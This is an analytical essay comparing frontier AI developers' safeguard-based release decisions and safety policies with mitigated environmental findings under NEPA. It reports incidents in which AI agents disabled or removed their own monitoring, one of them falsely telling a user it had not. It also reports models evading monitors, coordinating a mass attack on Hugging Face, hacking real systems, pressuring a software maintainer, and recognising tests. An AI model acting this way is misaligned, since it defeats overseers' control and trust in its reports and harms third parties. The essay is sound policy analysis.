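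Developers may also misjudge their competitors. They often struggle to measure their own models' capabilities, and competitors keep some safeguards secret. A company that wants to release a model soon has an incentive to overrate the capabilities of a competitor's model and underrate its safeguards.

Standards can slip over time even when each comparison is accurate. If each new release is allowed to add up to 5 percent to the existing risk, the total could more than double after 15 releases, although every developer could truthfully say that it added very little. CEQ had the same worry about projects whose effects are insignificant individually but add up.

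Standards can also fall quickly. If one developer's safeguards stop half of all attempts at misuse, OpenAI could in principle reduce its own from 95 percent to just over 50, provided it judged the overall risk unchanged. A third company could then cite two weakly protected models instead of one to justify weakening its own safeguards. OpenAI's promise to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's prevents it from falling below the weakest company's level, but that level still determines how far everyone else may lower their standards.

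Anthropic's 2026 policy describes the previous one as committing the company to keep absolute risk at acceptable levels whatever others did. That description is generous, because the May 2025 version already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent ones. Under the new policy, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the company's public mission, must approve a risk report when marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. Anthropic must also acknowledge risks that are significant in absolute terms.

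In its new policy, Anthropic promises to delay development of "highly capable" models, meaning those that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up, in two cases. It will delay as needed if it has a clear lead and cannot yet show that it has contained catastrophic risk, or if all its competitors have strong safeguards and it has not matched them. Neither promise applies when a careless competitor is close behind, which is probably when commercial pressure is greatest. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but does not commit to doing so.

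### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organizations because the model could find and exploit software flaws. In June, the company released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. According to its announcement, safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model instead.

If the two models were about equally good at hacking, Anthropic could not defend the wider release by citing a lack of ability, so the argument that Fable 5 would not help ordinary users attack computer systems had to rest mainly on the safeguards. Conclusions about other dangers, such as the model acting against its instructions, depended much less on a system for redirecting users' requests. The two months between the releases may also have reduced the risk, since the selected organizations could use Mythos Preview to fix flaws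 in their own software.

### The release of Astra

OpenAI published a fuller account of a similar decision that summer. On August 7 it determined that a model called Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, concluded that it had. In expert-led tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected web browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer when the browser opened a file. It also found a way for an ordinary user to gain full control of a hardened operating system.

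The 2025 framework contained no safeguard standard for this level and required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified one. OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks after another of its models broke into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's largest planned training run was still on hold on August 18, while smaller-scale work continued. It is debatable whether that satisfied the framework, since OpenAI had not yet concluded that Astra was over the threshold. In any case, the company was working out what safeguards a Critical model needed while it prepared one for release.

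OpenAI distinguished two dangers. The first was that criminals might use Astra to attack others. OpenAI trained the model to refuse more requests, added classifiers, applied stricter limits to suspicious accounts, and initially restricted the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. In one set of tests using jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

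The second danger was that Astra might attack something without being asked. OpenAI gave both models very hard hacking exercises and deliberately included a chance to break into the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. Sol tried to break in during 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI also added monitoring that can stop the model partway through a task.

On September 1, OpenAI concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". It released Astra two days later, less than four weeks after the first determination. The conclusion is about the risk that remains with the safeguards in place, and OpenAI did not defend it by comparing Astra with competitors' models. For misuse, the conclusion depends almost entirely on the safeguards, because OpenAI had already found that the model could cause such harm. For unauthorized attacks, it depends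 first on how Astra tends to behave and second on monitoring. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers told it to try.

### The same steps side by side

| Step | Mitigated FONSI | Release of a capable model |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | A significant effect, under a federal statute | A dangerous capability, under the developer's own policy |
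| Assessor | A federal agency, sometimes working from the applicant's draft | The developer |
| Measure | Often a permit condition that the applicant carries out after approval | Safeguards that the developer builds before release and runs afterwards |
| Finding | The remaining effects are not significant | The remaining risk is sufficiently minimized (OpenAI) or justified by the benefits (Anthropic) |
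| What the finding avoids | A longer study | Delaying, restricting or withholding the model |
| Checking | Mostly up to the agency | Mostly up to the developer, with some outside review |

A developer can revise the thresholds in its own policy, whereas the Corps cannot rewrite NEPA to suit an application. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and three of the updates changed or clarified a capability threshold. It publishes the changes, and its board must approve them. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August, the same month it was assessing Astra. Policies for a fast-moving technology need revision, and a new version may be stricter. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a developer changed a threshold because it had learned something or because a model was about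 to cross it.

A county that fails to get a mitigated FONSI may still get its road after an EIS, but under OpenAI's framework, a developer without adequate safeguards should not release the model at all. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists commitments to halt development as a common feature of such policies. An AI developer therefore has more at stake in the judgment and is more tempted to decide that its safeguards are good enough.

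An AI developer earns money from the model it is judging. Agencies have mixed motives too, since the FAA let SpaceX draft the Starship assessment, but the FAA does not sell rocket launches. Anthropic recommends in its policy that third parties eventually decide which safety arguments are adequate. For now, the policy requires outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information, or if the trust asks for a review.

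Developers are also freer than permit holders to change what they promised. When an Anthropic risk report describes a safeguard, the company commits either to maintain it or to report noteworthy changes, generally in a later report. A county that laid a different number of culverts than its permit required would still be in violation if it reported the change six months later. Disclosure laws have begun to add some outside pressure, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company's practices fit the new requirements in California and the European Union.

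### Where safeguards differ from culverts

Developers' most important advantage is that they can test many safeguards before release. When the Corps signs its finding, the culverts have not been built. OpenAI could report how often the finished model refused a forbidden request. In terms of the four-step chain in the marsh example, a developer can build the measure and gather some evidence that it works before anyone relies on it.

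A developer can also repair a safeguard after release. If someone finds a new jailbreak, the developer can retrain a classifier within days or withdraw the model. This resembles Karkkainen's contingent FONSI, in which the approval stays open to correction. But the developer can do this only while it controls the model's weights, the learned numbers that make the model work. Anyone who steals or downloads the weights can remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot put them back.

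Being free to adjust safeguards can also lead developers to weaken them. A developer pays for its safeguards every day, whereas a culvert costs the county almost nothing once it is installed. OpenAI estimated that its monitoring in training and testing used roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitored. It also expected Astra's safeguards to interrupt some legitimate users and planned to recalibrate them to reduce this. Recalibration may improve the safeguards, but a company losing customers has a reason to accept a little more risk each time it makes a change.

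Unlike a culvert that may fill with silt, safeguards against misuse also face opponents who learn and look for weak points. Suppose classifiers caught 90 percent (an invented figure) of the jailbreak requests that Astra failed to refuse. About 0.85 percent of attempts would then succeed, and someone who made 100 independent attempts would have a 57 percent chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, and the developer can close an account after the first few. Still, a safeguard's high success rate in tests is less reassuring when attackers can keep trying.

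The worst harms may also be impossible to undo. OpenAI's framework tracks a danger only if the harm would be immediate or could not be remedied. The county can add a culvert when the water level starts to fall, but monitoring may give no such warning before someone releases a pathogen. Averages are also less useful here than for wetlands, because if safeguards hold at 19 companies and fail at the twentieth, that failure could cause more harm than the other safeguards prevented.

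## What is known about whether AI safeguards are in place and work

The case for releasing Astra or Fable 5 depends on safeguards, much as the case for the marsh road depends on culverts. For that case to hold, the developer has to keep its promise in force, somebody has to check, and the safeguards have to be running and effective. Some public evidence exists on each point, but most of it comes from the developers, and nearly all of it concerns Anthropic and OpenAI, perhaps only because they publish more than their competitors.

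### A security standard changed just before it applied

In May 2025 Anthropic was about to apply its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time. Its policy required them for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The safeguards included a security standard meant to prevent the theft of a model's weights. On May 14, about a week before announcing that Claude Opus 4 would be released under ASL-3, Anthropic changed a footnote about which thieves the standard covered.

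The old version left out only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but the new one left out all "sophisticated" insiders. Anthropic defined these as anyone who has standing access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. The company still had to guard against other employees, criminal gangs, terrorists and corporate spies.

Anthropic called the revision minor and explained it in the policy's changelog. It argued that a weapons disaster caused by amateurs would require many people to have an unprotected model, and that they were more likely to get one through a jailbreak anyone could copy than through theft. It also said that few employees were capable of stealing the weights. The other danger that triggered ASL-3 was a model able to do the work of a junior AI researcher. In that case, Anthropic was mainly worried that the model would sabotage the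 company from inside, which could happen without anyone stealing the weights.

The point about jailbreaks is reasonable, but a thief might take a model for its commercial value and let it spread afterwards. The exclusion is also hard to separate from the rest of the standard, because a criminal gang, which the standard still covered, could break in by taking over the account of an employee it no longer covered. How much this matters depends on how many employees could request access, which the policy did not specify.

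The timing raises the question of whether Anthropic's defenses met the old standard. They may have, perhaps through temporary measures that were too burdensome to keep. When it activated ASL-3, Anthropic wrote that it would keep improving its protection against more sophisticated insider threats, which suggests unfinished work but doesn't prove a violation. If the Corps changed the marsh road's permit from ten culverts to eight a week before the inspection, a county with eight culverts would pass, and readers of the inspection report wouldn't learn that two had been dropped from the requirement.

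Anthropic had dropped an earlier promise less visibly. In its 2023 policy, it committed to defining the next safety level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the May 2025 policy still did not define ASL-4. A spokesperson called the 2023 version "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision. The main version history did not mention the removal, but a marked-up copy linked from the same page did.

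### The end of a promise to pause

Under the 2025 policy, if a model needed ASL-3 security and Anthropic had not yet achieved it, the company would stop training equally or more capable models until it had. As a last resort, it would withdraw the model from use or delete the weights. Version 3 of the policy, in February 2026, removed the commitment to pause. The company now sets itself public goals in a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" and grades its own progress toward them. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic does not treat the goals as hard commitments, though it thinks falling short would "reflect poorly" on it.

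Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. The thresholds had turned out to be much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests it could run, so it could not argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and stronger models are available by the time such studies finish. Anthropic also said that the federal government had done little about AI safety, and that one company might be unable to build some of the safeguards that later levels would require. It cited a RAND report's conclusion that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

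Anthropic could have defined the later levels to be easy to meet, but it argued that this would have betrayed the policy's purpose. That is a fair point, and it is better to back away from a commitment openly than to hide it. But Anthropic also had a commercial reason. According to Firstpost, it told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" as well as the lack of effective regulation.

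GovAI notes that version 3 did not lower the safeguards already in place, so models in use in February were as well protected after the change as before it. The change affects what Anthropic must do if its safeguards fall behind a future model. In April Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause appropriate, but this does not oblige it to pause, just as the county may install more culverts than its permit requires but does not have to.

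### Did GPT-5.3-Codex need more safeguards?

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI did this as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold. Fortune (2026) reported that the safeguards included safety training, automated monitoring, and restricted access to the most advanced functions.

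The Midas Project, a watchdog group, interpreted OpenAI's framework as also requiring safeguards against misalignment, the danger that a model acts against the intentions of the people in charge of it. The group accused OpenAI of violating California's AI safety law by releasing the model without these safeguards.

OpenAI said the group had misread the framework but admitted that the wording was "ambiguous". According to Fortune (2026), the company said the extra safeguards are needed only if a model combines High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in testing. OpenAI gave this interpretation in the safety report it released with the model.

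The two sides therefore disagree mostly about what OpenAI had promised. The courts in the NEPA cases could at least read a permit condition written by someone other than the developer. Here OpenAI wrote the framework, interpreted it and judged whether the model met the condition. It was also more cautious about one half of the test than the other. It assumed the model had reached High because it could not rule that out, but it left out the extra safeguards because it had no evidence of autonomy.

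A similar dispute followed in July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had been treating its newest model, GPT-5.6, as High. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the model seemed to lack some of the protections a High rating should trigger, and some asked whether it should be rated Critical. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if the attack did not meet the Critical threshold, OpenAI had to explain how that threshold worked.

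### Safeguards that were missing

Anthropic itself reported the clearest case of a missing safeguard. It cites its classifiers for biological weapons among its main reasons for thinking its models are safe to release. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic disclosed that these classifiers had been off during 133 million exchanges between its models and contractors. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, says the gap lasted 11 months and that Anthropic downgraded a verdict from its previous report, in February.

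The practical danger was probably smaller than if the classifiers had failed for the public, since a company can usually identify its contractors. But Anthropic first activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, so if the 11 months were consecutive, they must have included February 2026. The company apparently reached its verdict while one of the safeguards it relied on was partly missing. This is a failure of the third step in the four-step chain. Finding it required someone to check whether the classifiers were switched on for everyone, because testing them more thoroughly would not have revealed it.

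The same report disclosed other lapses, which Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, lists in *Anthropic Risk Report*. In one, AI agents with access to sensitive resources ran without restrictions or monitoring. In another, Anthropic's training exposed models' written reasoning to grading. Developers monitor models partly by reading this reasoning, and a model that earns better grades for reasoning that looks good may learn to write what its graders like, so the monitor would catch less even though it was still running.

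*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents in which a different kind of safeguard failed. Anthropic was testing how well its Claude models could hack, using exercises built by an outside partner. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the setup to the open internet, and they gained unauthorized access to real systems belonging to other people. As is standard in such tests, Anthropic had left off the cyber safeguards that come with its released models, which made it especially important to isolate the simulation.

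Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts of its tests. The search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access, and the company noticed them only in August, while collecting material to share with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. These transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, using Claude to review the 9.2 million that an initial filter flagged, and found no other case as severe.

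This search was much more thorough than any the Corps did for its wetland permits. It found a failure that would otherwise have stayed unknown, but it came late. Testing whether a supposedly sealed network can reach the internet is far easier than predicting what a model will do there, yet nobody seems to have tested the network well enough before the exercises began.

It can also be unclear afterward whether a safeguard was running. Before the November 2026 elections, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had seven chatbots tested on questions about how to vote. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) reports that 14 percent of the answers in October were wrong or outdated, including one in three of Claude's. Anthropic responded that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its interface for software developers. The nonprofit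 replied that it had gotten similar results from Claude's website.

If Anthropic is right, the test partly measured Claude without its election safeguards, which would still matter to anyone using a product built on the developer interface. If the nonprofit is right, the safeguards on the website did not help much. A wrong polling date is far less serious than the catastrophes that safety policies address, but the episode shows how hard it is for outsiders to evaluate a safeguard when they cannot tell whether it was on.

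### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

AI agents can remove safeguards themselves, whereas a missing culvert is always the result of a person's mistake or decision. In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which agents had removed safeguards during internal coding work.

On October 3, an agent that was repairing software turned off the automatic alerts to OpenAI's security team. Someone had earlier told it not to send messages while it searched the company's chat history, and it took this as a reason to suppress the alerts too. Three days later, OpenAI discovered that another agent, whose task was to move a program, had removed the program's connection to the monitoring system so that the result would match a reference version. The agent then told the user that it had not removed the monitor.

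ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that both agents considered whether to preserve the monitoring and decided that routine instructions allowed them to weaken it. OpenAI thinks this could be "benign" over-persistence, in which an agent tries too hard to finish its task, but does not claim to have a satisfying explanation. It is developing tests for whether models tend to evade monitoring, and is trying to make monitors harder to disable. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that OpenAI did not rate these incidents among its most severe.

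No harm seems to have followed, and OpenAI caught both cases. The false denial is the more worrying part, because the easiest way to check work is to ask whoever did it. The Corps relied heavily on reports from its permit holders, and that kind of evidence is less useful when an agent misreports what it did. The cases also matter for Astra, because OpenAI's argument that the model would not attack anyone unasked depended partly on monitoring.

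The attack on Hugging Face was much larger. METR investigated it and found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had supposedly isolated from each other, had communicated through an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. If the isolation had worked, one agent's bad idea could not have spread to hundreds of others.

### What outside reviewers could see

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments. These reviews are the closest thing in AI to GAO's audits of the Corps, and they are a useful record of how sound Anthropic's arguments are.

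| Date of Anthropic's assessment | Anthropic's conclusion | METR's view |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | The risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 is very low but not negligible | Anthropic may be overconfident about the reliability of its monitoring |
| February 2026 | The risk from models automating research and development is very low | The report does not adequately support this |
| August 2026, on misalignment | The risk of catastrophic harm is low | Probably right, but mainly because the models' capabilities are limited |
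| August 2026, on automating research | The risk of catastrophe is low | Right, but the models may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold |

The first two reviews are METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. The third is the most important for judging safeguards. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic's conclusion as their best guess, but they based little of that agreement on its safeguards or on how it trains models to behave. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that their own methods would have detected a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public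 version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

If METR is right, Anthropic's finding on misalignment resembles an ordinary FONSI more than a mitigated one, because it would mostly hold even if the safeguards failed. That is reassuring for the models Anthropic had in July, but a finding that depends on limited capabilities will hold only until a more capable model arrives. By then, the monitoring will need to be better than METR found it. The review covers the danger of a model acting on its own, not how well Anthropic's classifiers stop people who want to make weapons.

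The fourth review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had crossed the early warning threshold by then. So two groups of specialists with access to much of the same evidence can disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold.

The terms of access limit what these reviews can establish. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could examine its reasoning but not inspect the systems it described. Anthropic redacted nothing, but it could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, a power the Corps did not have over GAO.

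METR received much more confidential data for the November review, but the public saw less of it. METR reports in a companion document, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that redactions had affected the evidence behind them. This is a sensible compromise, since a reviewer who promised to publish everything would be shown very little, but it means readers have to trust METR's judgment where they might have preferred to check it.

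Other developers have had less of this scrutiny. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* gives the results of a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risk from AI agents working inside the companies. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and non-public information about how it monitored them. All four took part voluntarily, and even Anthropic's policy requires outside review only in certain cases. According to Mowshowitz, the company's trust had not used its power to request a review for the August report.

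### What tests can predict

A developer's ability to test its safeguards before release is worth less if the model behaves differently when it suspects a test.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, examined a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 for *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In 96 percent of cases, the model considered that it might be in an evaluation of its alignment. Good behavior in such a test is weaker evidence about real use, just as a restaurant's cleanliness during an announced inspection is weak evidence about the rest of the year. The finding doesn't show, however, that the model behaved better because of its suspicion.

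In a July test run by the institute, with internet access on and cyber safeguards off, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained it. The institute reported no resulting harm. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes how the institute replayed the scenario. Telling the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test did not make it attack less often, even though it often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful.

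A developer can't establish how a model will act by asking it what would be right. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so the institute's results can't fully distinguish better behavior from better recognition of tests. Because the cyber safeguards were off, the incident is evidence of how much those safeguards may have to prevent, but it is little evidence of whether they would have prevented it.

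Cotra (2026), an AI safety researcher, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies report how their models score on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those tests. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control. Cotra therefore thinks that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, since developers do not make structured, standardized claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute. Safeguards against misuse are easier to test because a tester can count how many forbidden requests a classifier blocks, although determined attackers will try things that the tester did not.

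### What the law requires anyone to check

Governments have begun to require some disclosure, and a few rules will soon require outside audits.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What the developer must do | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | No annual audit |
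| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours | No annual audit |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Similar to the California and New York laws | Annual independent audit from 2028 |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act | Write a safety framework; report on models to the EU's AI Office | Outside evaluation of models, with exceptions |
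| White House accord | Voluntary; signed September 2026 | Form an internal safety team | Outside auditor hired by December 31, 2026 |

The California and New York laws mainly require publication. A developer covered by SB 53 must also follow the framework it publishes, which is the basis of the Midas Project's complaint. This gives the developer's promises some legal force, as a permit condition does for a promise to build a culvert. But the developer chooses what to promise, and no state inspector visits to check whether its classifiers are on. New York's law applies to large developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so a $1 million fine would equal less than an hour of its revenue.

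Incident reporting rules give the public some information about how well safeguards work, because a serious incident is often a sign that one failed. But the rules cannot reveal that a safeguard was missing if nobody exploited the gap. For example, 133 million unfiltered conversations probably would not count as a reportable incident if none of them led to harm.

Illinois goes furthest, with a statute that the law firm Morrison Foerster describes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The value of these audits will depend on what the auditors examine. If they compare a company's conduct with its own framework, they will be doing implementation monitoring. Such an audit might well have caught the missing classifiers, but it would not necessarily show whether active classifiers could stop a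 skilled attacker. Anthropic made the same distinction in its 2025 policy when it promised roughly yearly outside reviews of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

The EU code comes closer to checking performance because in many cases it calls for outside evaluators to test the models themselves. A company that does not sign the code must still comply with the AI Act but can do so in another way.

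The White House accord has the nearest deadline. Reuters reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so the auditors may start work before they know exactly which standards to apply. "Internal controls" usually means the procedures a company uses to police itself, which suggests that these audits, too, would check implementation. Because the commitments are voluntary, it is unclear what would happen to a company that missed the deadline.

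Courts may examine the performance of safeguards sooner. On November 16 California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. If the case goes ahead, OpenAI will probably have to hand over documents about what it knew and which safeguards it had in place. Courts examine safeguards only after they fail, but can do so in more detail than any of the disclosure laws require.

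### Why there is no compliance rate

Researchers drew a random sample from a list of California wetland permits, visited the sites and found that 46 percent of the files met every condition. Nobody has done a comparable study of AI safeguards. There is no public list of the safeguards each developer has promised, and outsiders cannot check them by walking around a data center.

The closest thing to a compliance audit is Anthropic's 2024 review of itself, after a year under its first policy. Anthropic found a few shortfalls. One round of tests had finished three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for getting a model to perform at its best, so they could have underestimated its abilities. Anthropic judged that all of these shortfalls posed minimal risk. It did not report how many requirements it had checked, so readers cannot calculate a rate of noncompliance.

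Published incidents don't show whether one company's AI agents misbehave more than another's, because the number published depends partly on how hard each company looks. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, a Fortune article from October 2026, counted 19 cases of misbehaving agents that OpenAI had published by the middle of that month, most of them from May or June. The agents of a company that has published none may misbehave just as often. Anthropic found its fourth hacking incident only because it was gathering transcripts for METR. A developer that never looks will have no incidents to publish, just as the Corps had no record of violations at the sites it had not inspected.

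Even when the counts are honest, it is hard to choose what to divide them by. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is a tiny rate, but Anthropic deliberately searched widely, and most of those transcripts probably gave the model no chance to attack anyone. The rate among tests with accidental internet access would be much higher and more informative. Similarly, 133 million unfiltered exchanges could be a large or tiny share of the total, but that share would matter less than what the contractors could have asked for.

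A useful estimate of how often safeguards are in place and work would require a list, fixed at the time of release, of every safeguard that a developer's conclusion depended on. An independent party would then have to check on randomly chosen days whether each safeguard was running for every group of users, and test a sample of the safeguards against skilled attackers. The Illinois audits could eventually produce such figures if the auditors use the same method at every company and publish their findings.
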